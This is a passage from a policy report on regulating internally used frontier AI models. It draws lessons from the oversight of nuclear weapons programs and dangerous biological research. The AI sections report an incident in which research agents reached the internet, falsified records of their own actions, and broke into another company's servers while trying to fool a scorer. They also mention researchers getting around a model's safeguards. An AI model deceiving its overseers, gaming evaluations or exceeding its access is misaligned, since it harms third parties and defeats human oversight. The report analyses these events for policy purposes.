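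The legal status of internal use also affects how much the regulator would learn. Under the Code, a signatory must submit a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal-only systems the regulator would mainly receive the company's general safety framework. But if Recital 97 means that internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should also be due.

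Where the Code applies, it handles changes to a model better than the state laws do. A company has to update its report when, for example, it gives a model new tools or much more computing power to run on. However, the company itself judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety, and it could dismiss a series of small changes one at a time.

### Federal orders and bills

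President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An internal-only model has no release date, so the framework would never apply to it. Even if a company planned to release a model, it could use it internally for months before the 30 days began.

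The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

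Export controls are the federal power best able to reach an internal model because they do not depend on release. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a restriction could apply to a company's own foreign employees. But the government can only restrict a model it knows about. Restricting access by nationality is also a poor safety measure, since an American employee could misuse the model just as badly, and an AI agent can escape its limits whoever supervises it.

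Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covered, so its rules would determine how far the bill applied to unreleased models.

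Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI as saying that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that slips out of control. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that kill-switch proposals leave dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off, and when this would be justified. What to shut off is particularly hard to decide for an internal model, because switching off one model might mean stopping a training run, hundreds of agents, or the software that monitors other agents.

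The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could ask a developer for its code, training data and model weights, which is far more than California receives. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without taking part in the programme, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore not threaten a company that had no plans to release its model. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill without anyone detecting it.

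### Would any of these rules have covered the Hugging Face attack?

California told reporters that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reason is in the law's definitions, which set out four categories of incident. New York's law uses the same four categories, though it was not yet in effect.

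| Definition | What it requires | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE: tampering with or theft of weights | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE: catastrophic harm | Harm from a risk on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No known harm on that scale |
| SB 53 and RAISE: loss of control | Loss of control that causes death or injury | Control was lost, but there were no known injuries |
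| SB 53 and RAISE: deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |
| EU Code of Practice: serious incident | Includes a serious cybersecurity breach, even if the model is never released | Probably, if the Act covers the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act: loss-of-control scenario | A risky action that the developer did not intend | Yes |

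Of the four categories, deception comes closest to applying. Some agents had falsified records of their own actions, and the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how to fool OpenAI's scorer. The exclusion for tests that deliberately provoke deception probably would not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. It is less clear that the deception met the final condition, a materially higher risk of mass death or $1 billion in losses. California could reasonably decide that small falsifications and an attack with limited damage did not show such a risk, but one could also argue that a model able to break into another company's production servers without instructions had shown it.

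If training the research prototype took fewer than 10^26 operations, it was not a frontier model as SB 53 defines the term, and the law would not have required a report on it under any of the four categories.

SB 53 could still apply to the attack even though it was not a reportable incident. If the models were above the threshold, OpenAI still had to follow its published framework and submit summaries of its internal risk assessments. The state could in principle penalize a company that broke its own framework, even if nobody was hurt.

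A shorter deadline would have made no difference in July. OpenAI found out on July 19 and 20 that its agents were involved and announced it on July 21, within both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline. But an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet around May 26. If the law had treated that as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to notify California by about June 10 and New York by about May 29, well before the break-in. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would therefore do more good than shortening the deadline, though it would also produce many reports of harmless incidents for the state to sort through.

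The Kill Switch Act's definition, by contrast, is broad enough to cover the attack, as reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), but a shutdown order would probably have come too late. OpenAI began stopping its agents the day it noticed the attack on its own systems, two days before it told the public. It could already have stopped them in June, but its on-call staff advised that there was no need. Requiring companies to maintain a way to shut down their AI systems helps only if someone recognizes the danger and uses it.

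### Proposals to change SB 53

According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed the year before. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that staff would catch serious incidents such as break-ins. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

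OpenAI's proposal addresses what went wrong, because the company had not been monitoring the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI may also have wanted to burden its competitors with costs it was already paying. It said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and a meaningful amount of computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a technology executive, Darren Kimura, who said that smaller rivals might not have the resources to absorb such costs. But most of SB 53's duties already exempt companies with $500 million or less in revenue, and lawmakers could apply the same limit to new ones.

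California would also have to require developers to report more of the incidents that monitoring finds, because monitoring alone would not inform the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. It would also have required them to report when a model acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack might have qualified, although OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk under that bill too.

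In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support building on the current law, SB 53. They argue that it was designed to deal with a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and uses their disclosures to inform later policy. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own development.

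They also describe the approach as giving public bodies the power to verify what companies claim. SB 53 gives those bodies little such power. The Office of Emergency Services can receive and review reports, and the attorney general can sue over false statements, but the law does not let the office inspect a company's records or test its models.

The American Enterprise Institute also favors mandatory transparency as the starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against laws that prescribe particular filters or tests, but a weaker one against giving the state access to evidence, since a power to inspect records does not go out of date when the technology changes.

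### When a frontier model falls below the threshold

SB 53 and RAISE count the computing power used to train a model, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This measure is convenient because a company can estimate it before training starts, when it is much harder to predict what the finished model will be able to do.

A training-compute threshold may already miss many of the models that lawmakers had in mind. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

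One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but the duties apply only to its frontier models. The company would not have to produce a transparency report or a summary of internal risks for a powerful model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, because that is below the threshold. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to. Anthropic may publish the same information for such models, but it would be doing so voluntarily.

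This problem grows as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations this year and that better methods halve the requirement every eight months. Sixteen months later, a company could build an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The law would cover the first model but not the second, though both could do the same damage. If AI agents find better training methods, the requirement would drop faster, so internal use of one model could help its successors fall outside the law.

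Kaplan was writing about released models. An unreleased model might be much larger, particularly if a company keeps it internal because it is expensive to serve. It might be smaller if its developer trained it on data from a stronger model. SB 53's definition does not mention the compute used to produce that data.

Lawmakers can revise the figure. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour a simple numerical threshold, but lowering it would cover more models that pose little risk. The EU combines its lower threshold with a power to designate models on other grounds, such as their abilities. Kwon and Casper suggest another measure for internal models, the total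 computing a company uses to run them. This would be harder to manipulate than a company's own description of how it uses a model, and it would cover a modest model that ran as thousands of agents, but it could miss a dangerous model that ran only briefly.

### Should research be exempt?

Lawmakers have reasons not to regulate research. Safety researchers often have to produce a dangerous behaviour to study it. If every experiment required a report, a team might run fewer of them or avoid the ones most likely to reveal a problem. Kwon and Casper accept that a broad rule could discourage useful experiments, and that companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details of how they build and test models secret. Such a rule would burden universities most, which have fewer lawyers and usually much smaller models.

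New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they carry out academic research on AI. EU law exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

Many of the most dangerous uses at an AI company occur in research. An exemption for any model that a company labels as research would have covered nearly everything about the Hugging Face attack. It would also cover automated AI R&D, since nearly all of it is research.

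Kwon and Casper argue that the EU exemption should protect projects such as models built for safety experiments, but not the use of AI to speed up work on a commercial model. They suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it has reduced safeguards. But a regulator would often have to rely on the company's own account of those facts.

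Access would be a better trigger than reduced safeguards alone, which would catch much of the safety research that an exemption ought to protect. A helpful-only model on an isolated machine can do little direct damage, but the same model could do a great deal if it could reach the internet or the code that trains its successor. A law could exempt experiments on isolated machines and cover those with such access, whatever the company called them. Companies can be wrong about isolation, as OpenAI was when it believed its agents had no internet access, so the exemption should end as soon as the isolation fails, and the company should then have to report the failure.

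## How have secret weapons programs been overseen?

The United States has run secret weapons programs since the Second World War. The public learns little about them, but many still answer to people outside the program, such as a few members of Congress or scientists from a rival laboratory. Congress and the executive branch built these arrangements piecemeal, and at least one of them is now weakening.

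### From a handful of legislators to a committee

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had very little outside oversight. Patterson (1945), then Under Secretary of War, wrote in a memo that Secretary of War Henry Stimson had discussed the project with the Speaker of the House and other leaders about a year earlier. When the War Department needed more money, officials mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House appropriations subcommittee in secret session. Statecraft's historical interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the number of lawmakers who knew about the project at seven or eight when congressional leaders were secretly passing $800 million for it. The project employed about 120,000 people, and Patterson noted that members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from their constituents.

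The few legislators who knew about the Manhattan Project could fund it but had little means of checking how it spent the money. When Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating war spending, asked about the unexplained costs, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Aftergood (2014), who studies government secrecy, argues that the project's hidden budget and minimal notice to Congress set the pattern for later secret programs.

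After the Second World War, Congress strengthened its oversight of atomic weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of them and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which meant it had to disclose even projects the committee did not know to ask about.

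The Joint Committee also had its own staff and could write bills, which joint committees normally cannot do. Members who served for many years came to know the subject well, but they also became enthusiasts for nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics complained that one small group was both promoting the technology and supervising it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

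### Special access programs

A special access program is a classified program with tighter access limits than its classification level requires. Even someone with a top-secret clearance can't see it unless an official adds them to the program's list. The Pentagon has used this status for stealth aircraft, and the government has also kept some biodefense projects secret.

Congress passed the main law on secret weapons programs in 1987. Under section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon cannot start one until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed. The program doesn't need the committees' approval, but they control its money, so the wait gives members time to object effectively. The law also requires two annual reports. One gives each program's purpose, milestones, past costs and expected costs for several years ahead. The other justifies each new program and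 identifies existing ones that resemble it, which helps the committees spot duplicate programs.

The Secretary of Defense can withhold details from these reports, case by case, if including them would harm national security. The details then go only to the chairman and senior minority member of each of the six committees and subcommittees named in the law. At most 12 members of Congress therefore receive them, not many more than knew about the Manhattan Project. But they come from both parties, and the Secretary has to give them a reason for withholding the details from the reports. This exception does not cover the advance notice of a new program, so the full committees should at least know that the program exists.

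Twelve busy politicians are still a weak check on a complicated program. They can rarely discuss it with colleagues or consult an outside expert, and in briefings they hear only what the program's managers choose to include.

It is also unclear whether the annual reports are still required. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the duty to submit them ended on December 31, 2021, but the code's *Special access programs* section still contained it in August 2026. The requirement for advance notice has no end date.

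Congress has had to keep extending these rules because agencies could easily avoid them by restricting access under a different label. A near copy of section 119 covers programs that the Pentagon protects with "alternative compensatory control measures", another label for limiting who may know about a program. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* applies the same 30-day wait to the agency that builds nuclear weapons. Another section requires an annual report to congressional leaders on sensitive programs that no other provision covers. The U.S. Code also bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' existing access to classified programs.

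### Laboratories that challenge each other

Few members of Congress could judge whether a nuclear warhead will work. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, so even the designers cannot set one off to find out. They rely on inspections, smaller experiments and computer models, and most outside scientists cannot check the results because they are secret.

The government has its weapons laboratories check one another. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. In 1995, President Clinton ordered an annual assessment of every weapon type, and Congress later made it law. *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes an assessment cycle of about 14 months. Staff take apart randomly chosen weapons and test the parts.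 For each factor that a weapon depends on, they compare the margin, or distance from the point of failure, with the uncertainty in their estimate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a part must deliver at least 100 units of energy and a laboratory calculates that it will deliver 130, a margin of 30. If the uncertainty is 15, the margin is twice the uncertainty and the weapon looks sound. But if another laboratory uses its own model and estimates the uncertainty at 40, the part might fail. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether someone competent has challenged the uncertainty estimate.

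The U.S. Code requires each laboratory's director to set up a "red team" for this, with experts from the other two laboratories. GAO found that red team members could interview employees without telling management first. It also found that some members were retired, which people at the laboratories thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments, so they had to work from data gathered by the people they were challenging.

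Los Alamos and Livermore added a deeper check in 2008. A team at one laboratory assesses the other's weapons with its own computer models, then reports directly to the director responsible for those weapons. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that some directors attributed the check's success to having no winner or loser. The teams can be frank because no funding depends on the result. In an earlier contest to design a replacement warhead, each team criticized the other's design in a large meeting attended by government officials. Both designs improved, but the contest left resentment at the laboratories that persisted when the Academies wrote their report.

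Outsiders have caught mistakes that good internal reviewers missed. Reviewers at Sandia laboratory missed a mathematical error in the design of a safety signal. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the Air Force made changes to deal with the problem.

Rivalry of this kind depends on real differences between the laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore have used different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves, so their results are more credible when they agree. The National Academies relayed a concern that this independence could suffer as staff moved between laboratories and officials encouraged the laboratories to share codes. About half of the roughly 800 reviews that each laboratory takes part in every year are entirely internal. Even after a good review, the Air Force and Navy have sometimes not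 made the recommended changes, perhaps because of cost.

The rules for sending the assessments to Congress are unusually strict. The laboratory directors and the general or admiral in charge of nuclear forces each write a report. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy may add comments, but they must send the reports to the President "without change", and the President sends them to Congress by March 15. If the President misses that deadline, the officials who wrote the reports must brief the defense committees themselves by March 30. These rules prevent anyone from softening the reports before they reach Congress, although the public never sees them.

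Academic scientists provide a further check through JASON, a group that has advised the government since 1960. Most members are university researchers with security clearances who spend part of the summer working on questions from agencies. In 2006, for example, JASON reviewed the laboratories' work on how plutonium ages. It agreed that the plutonium cores of most weapon types should last at least a century, which weakened the case for replacing them urgently.

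JASON's members have careers elsewhere, so they can risk giving unwelcome answers. But the group depends on sponsors to pay for its studies. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its contract with JASON after the group refused to accept DARPA's nominees as members, and another Pentagon office took over. In 2019 the Pentagon let the main contract lapse, and the nuclear weapons agency became the sponsor. Having several possible sponsors has allowed the group to continue, but it normally studies only what a sponsor asks about.

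### A safety board that cannot give orders

Building and dismantling nuclear weapons can also harm workers and people living nearby. The Department of Energy, which owns the factories and laboratories, is responsible for both production and safety, and during the Cold War it often put production first. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to monitor the department from outside.

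GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes a board with seats for five experts and a staff of about 110, covering roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Inspectors work full time at five of the sites, and the Board publishes their weekly reports. The Board cannot fine the Department of Energy or shut down a plant. It can issue a formal recommendation, which it must publish, and the Secretary of Energy must reply in writing. In January 2024, for instance, it told the department that Los Alamos had not analysed some of the ways a truck carrying radioactive material could crash, such as driving off a cliff.

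The Board's influence therefore depends on its reputation, its access to information and how much ignoring it would embarrass a department. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in July 2026 that the department had cooperated fully for most of the past three decades. But between January and June 2026, the department explicitly refused eight requests for access, and the Board called the problems the most significant in its history.

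Some of the refusals ended access that the Board's staff had had for years, including to a regular call on which weapons sites discuss safety problems. The department gave various reasons, such as that some reports contained early deliberations or that some meetings dealt mainly with buildings outside the Board's remit. Officials' need for some room to discuss unfinished plans hardly justifies excluding safety inspectors from a safety call. Because of the access problems, the Board could not complete some reviews, including one of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas.

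The Board has also lost most of its members. It fell below a quorum in January 2025 and has had a single member, Patricia Lee, since October 18, 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. Without a quorum, it cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. The President left seats empty, which was enough to cause this without a repeal of the law, and the Senate's slow confirmations made it worse.

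Every six months, the law requires the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to tell Congress which of its written requests the Secretary of Energy has denied. A department can avoid a reported denial by not answering. In January 2026, the Board reported no formal denials, only delays. In April, Lee (2026) asked the Secretary to grant the outstanding requests or officially refuse them by May 30. No reply came, so the July report listed the unanswered requests as denials too.

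Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the dispute over the nuclear site in Nevada was continuing in late November, and that the Board said it could not see schedules of highly hazardous work. Congress knows that the department is withholding information, but it would have to act on that knowledge to resolve the dispute.

### Watching the people who handle the weapons

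Besides these checks from a distance, the armed forces have to make sure that no individual can misuse a weapon. Since the 1960s they have run a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear arms. It starts with a background investigation and a review of medical records. Supervisors then watch for warning signs such as heavy drinking, debt or a sudden change in behavior, and staff are supposed to report such problems in themselves and their colleagues.

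A commander can suspend someone from nuclear duties at once, without proving any wrongdoing. This suits a job where one bad decision could be catastrophic, but it also gives people a reason to hide their problems. A missile officer who asks for help with depression may be kept off duty for months. The program works best if staff expect to return to duty after treatment.

The two-person rule protects against the cases that screening misses. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Both people must be authorized, and each must know the job well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule can double the staff needed for a task, so the military reserves it for a small number of places and actions.

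Someone who sees a problem in a secret program cannot safely take it to a newspaper, but they can take it to an inspector general, an official inside a department who investigates waste, fraud and abuse and reports to both the department's head and Congress. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing some sensitive matters, but Congress must then be told.

A 1998 law gives staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies a more detailed procedure. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee or contractor may go to the committees directly, after telling the agency and following its security instructions.

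The procedure was tested in 2019, when the intelligence inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not send it to the committees within seven days. The inspector general then told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents, and they received it by the end of September. The acting director was able to delay the complaint, but the inspector general's direct access to Congress prevented him from suppressing it.

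Secrecy agreements cannot fully block these routes. Under the U.S. Code, agreements for people outside government who work on intelligence activities must not bar disclosures to Congress, or disclosures to an authorized official that are essential to reporting lawbreaking. The 1998 law created a route to Congress but did not forbid agencies from punishing people who used it. Congress did not ban such retaliation against intelligence staff until 2014.

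Workers' reports can also direct technical inspectors to problems. Workers at the Pantex plant raised concerns about the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly. The Safety Board investigated, and in October 2025 it identified 19 opportunities for improvement. The Energy Department missed the April 2026 deadline to respond.

### The A-12: bad news that did not travel

The A-12 was a stealth bomber that the Navy wanted to fly from aircraft carriers. It was a special access program, so Congress had the legal right to know about it. In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract worth about $4.8 billion to develop it.

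On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that the program was on track. About five weeks later, the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the date for the first flight and exceed the contract's maximum price by more than they could absorb. Cheney canceled the program on January 7, 1991, after the government had paid the contractors about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft.

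Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, investigated what had gone wrong. He found that people inside the program had figures pointing to serious delays and overruns well before Cheney testified, but that managers had given their superiors optimistic estimates. The Navy disciplined the program manager and two admirals.

Secrecy made the failure more likely. Fewer of the Pentagon's usual cost and engineering reviewers had access to the program, and reporters and most members of Congress could not ask about it. The contractors also blamed secrecy for their technical problems, arguing that the government had withheld what it knew from earlier stealth aircraft. The courts could not resolve that argument without exposing military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides roughly where they had been before the lawsuit. They settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation, for $400 million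 in aircraft and services.

But the main cause was that managers did not want to deliver bad news about a program they were trying to save. Secrecy mattered less, since Cheney was entitled to see every figure and people with clearances had already done the calculations. Beach thought the same thing could happen in any of the services, and he expected it to happen again. The case shows a limit of every law that requires a department to inform Congress, which is that a department can report accurately only what its leaders know. An outsider with access to the cost data in the spring of 1990 would have learned more than the Secretary did. The rule that nuclear laboratory directors' reports must go up unchanged guards against officials removing bad news along the way, though it wouldn't help if the directors' own staff withheld information from them.

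### Six missiles leave Minot

On August 29, 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and moving them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones.

Several people could have caught the mistake. The choice of missiles to be moved had changed late, but the crew that collected them used an outdated schedule. The rules required that crew, and the crews who towed and loaded the missiles, to check what was inside, but none of them did. The bomber then stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require. Before takeoff the next morning, a member of the aircrew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads. The plane flew to Louisiana and sat there for hours before a ground crew noticed.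 For about 36 hours, nobody in the Air Force knew that six of its nuclear weapons were missing from storage.

The people involved had passed the reliability screening, and none of them was a saboteur. The two-person rule gave little protection because whole crews shared a wrong assumption. More checkers would not have helped much if each trusted that the previous one had done the check. Minot's crews had made similar transfers many times. When a check almost never finds anything, staff begin to treat it as a formality, and managers may not notice because the work still gets done.

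Reporting upward worked much better than it had with the A-12. After the ground crew at Barksdale raised the alarm, the Defense Secretary and the President quickly found out. The public learned of the incident on September 5 from a newspaper for military readers, which had heard about it from officers. By October the Air Force had removed four commanders and stripped more than 60 airmen of their certification for nuclear work.

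These measures did not immediately fix the underlying problem, and Minot's bomb wing failed a nuclear inspection the following May. In March 2008 the Pentagon disclosed that in 2006 it had mistakenly sent Taiwan fuses for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries, and had taken well over a year to discover what it had sent. In June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian and military heads. An independent panel under a retired general, Larry Welch, had traced the flight from Minot to a long decline in senior leaders' attention to nuclear work after the Cold War. The rules for handling the missiles had remained strict on paper throughout that decline.

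## How has dangerous biological research been overseen?

Dangerous organisms occur in nature, and a trained person can grow more from a single vial, whereas nuclear weapons are kept at a small number of guarded sites. Universities, hospitals and companies work with these organisms, mostly without secrecy. The United States oversees this work through two systems that developed separately. The Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain organisms and toxins. Dual-use research policy covers experiments whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm, such as making a virus spread more easily.

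| | Select Agent Program | Dual-use research policy (July 2026 version) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Possessing a listed organism or toxin | An experiment that could make any harmful organism or toxin more dangerous |
| Legal basis | Acts of Congress | Conditions on federal funding |
| Who is covered | Anyone, public or private | Mainly institutions that take federal money for life science |
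| Who reviews the work | Federal inspectors | The researcher and the institution, then a government panel and the funder |
| What to report | Any theft, loss or release, immediately | Work that may have become a banned experiment, within 24 hours |
| Penalties | Loss of registration, fines, prosecution | Loss of funding, for up to five years |

### Controlling who has the organisms

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a member of a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland. Congress responded the next year with rules on shipping dangerous organisms, but laboratories could keep the organisms they already had without telling anyone, as long as they didn't ship them. Congress extended the rules to possession in 2002, after the anthrax letters.

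The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program. The list had 68 organisms and toxins in August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). A laboratory that wants to work with any of them must state which ones it will hold, in which rooms, for what work and with which staff. Inspectors visit before the work can start and may return unannounced. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against official records, and repeats the check every three years.

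About half the registered institutions hold "Tier 1" agents, the ones most suited to a deliberate attack. These institutions must also assess whether staff are trustworthy and keep monitoring them for signs of trouble, much as the armed forces do with people who handle nuclear weapons.

At the end of 2024, 230 institutions and 8,902 people had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. Inspectors made 196 visits that year, and the FBI ruled out 18 people through its checks. Nobody reported a theft, but there were nine reports of losses. In one case the institution found the missing material, and the other eight turned out to be errors in the records.

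There were also 273 reports of releases, which include any incident that exposes a worker, such as a needle prick or a bite from an infected animal. None made anyone ill. Registered institutions filed 83 of these reports. The other 190 came mostly from places like hospital laboratories, where staff can open a patient's sample without knowing what is in it. Those places accounted for 876 of the 945 people who needed medical follow-up. They have to report releases even though they don't have to register, so the government learns of exposures it would miss if only registered institutions reported.

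### Controlling the experiments

Rules on who may possess dangerous pathogens do little to stop the spread of knowledge about how to make them. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, and then published their method. Someone might have tried the same change on smallpox.

In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, including making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen spread more easily and helping it evade detection. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing, starting with the biosafety committees that universities already had. The government set up an advisory board of outside experts, as the committee had suggested, but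 for years did not require the reviews.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu showed why that delay mattered. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets. The advisory board first saw the work when the papers were ready for publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the papers leave out the methods. The following month, flu researchers paused such experiments, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

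In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both appeared in full, Kawaoka's in May and Fouchier's in June. Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, and that there was no practical way to give the details only to those who needed them. The viruses already existed by the time the board reviewed the papers, so it could only decide who would read about them.

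The government then moved the review earlier. A 2012 policy required funding agencies to look for worrying projects among those they supported, and a 2014 policy required institutions to do the same for their own research. Both policies covered only 15 organisms and toxins. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research.

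The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A panel from across the department would review such projects before NIH could fund them. But the panel reviewed only the projects NIH sent it, and NIH sent three in the first five years or so. In January 2023 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the framework didn't explain how likely a dangerous result had to be before a project needed review.

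In May 2024 the White House merged its separate rules for dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens. The institution and the funder would review dual-use research in general, and the list of agents covered would now include all select agents. Research that could create an enhanced pandemic pathogen would also need a review by the funder's parent department. Institutions had a year to prepare.

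### What replaced the 2024 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. On June 18 NIH gave institutions until June 30 to review all their ongoing work and report any that qualified (Elliott 2025).

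The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for some experiments that earlier policies would have sent for review. It names seven outcomes, including making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or evade detection, and recreating an extinct one. Several are close to the Fink committee's. The ban covers experiments that aim at one of these outcomes, or have a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society.

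Research that might produce a dangerous result goes to a single government-wide panel, which has about 90 days to advise the funder. The panel makes sure the project is not banned, so the researchers must submit a plan for changing the experiment to avoid that result. Officials can ask for a decision within 30 days in an emergency or if the work is critical to national security.

The policy formally replaces the 2024 rules and the earlier ones, but it was not fully working by late 2026. Funding agencies had until November 17 to tell institutions how to apply it. A week after that deadline, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as awaiting NIH's requirements and the research flagged in 2025 as on hold. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

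### The anthrax letters

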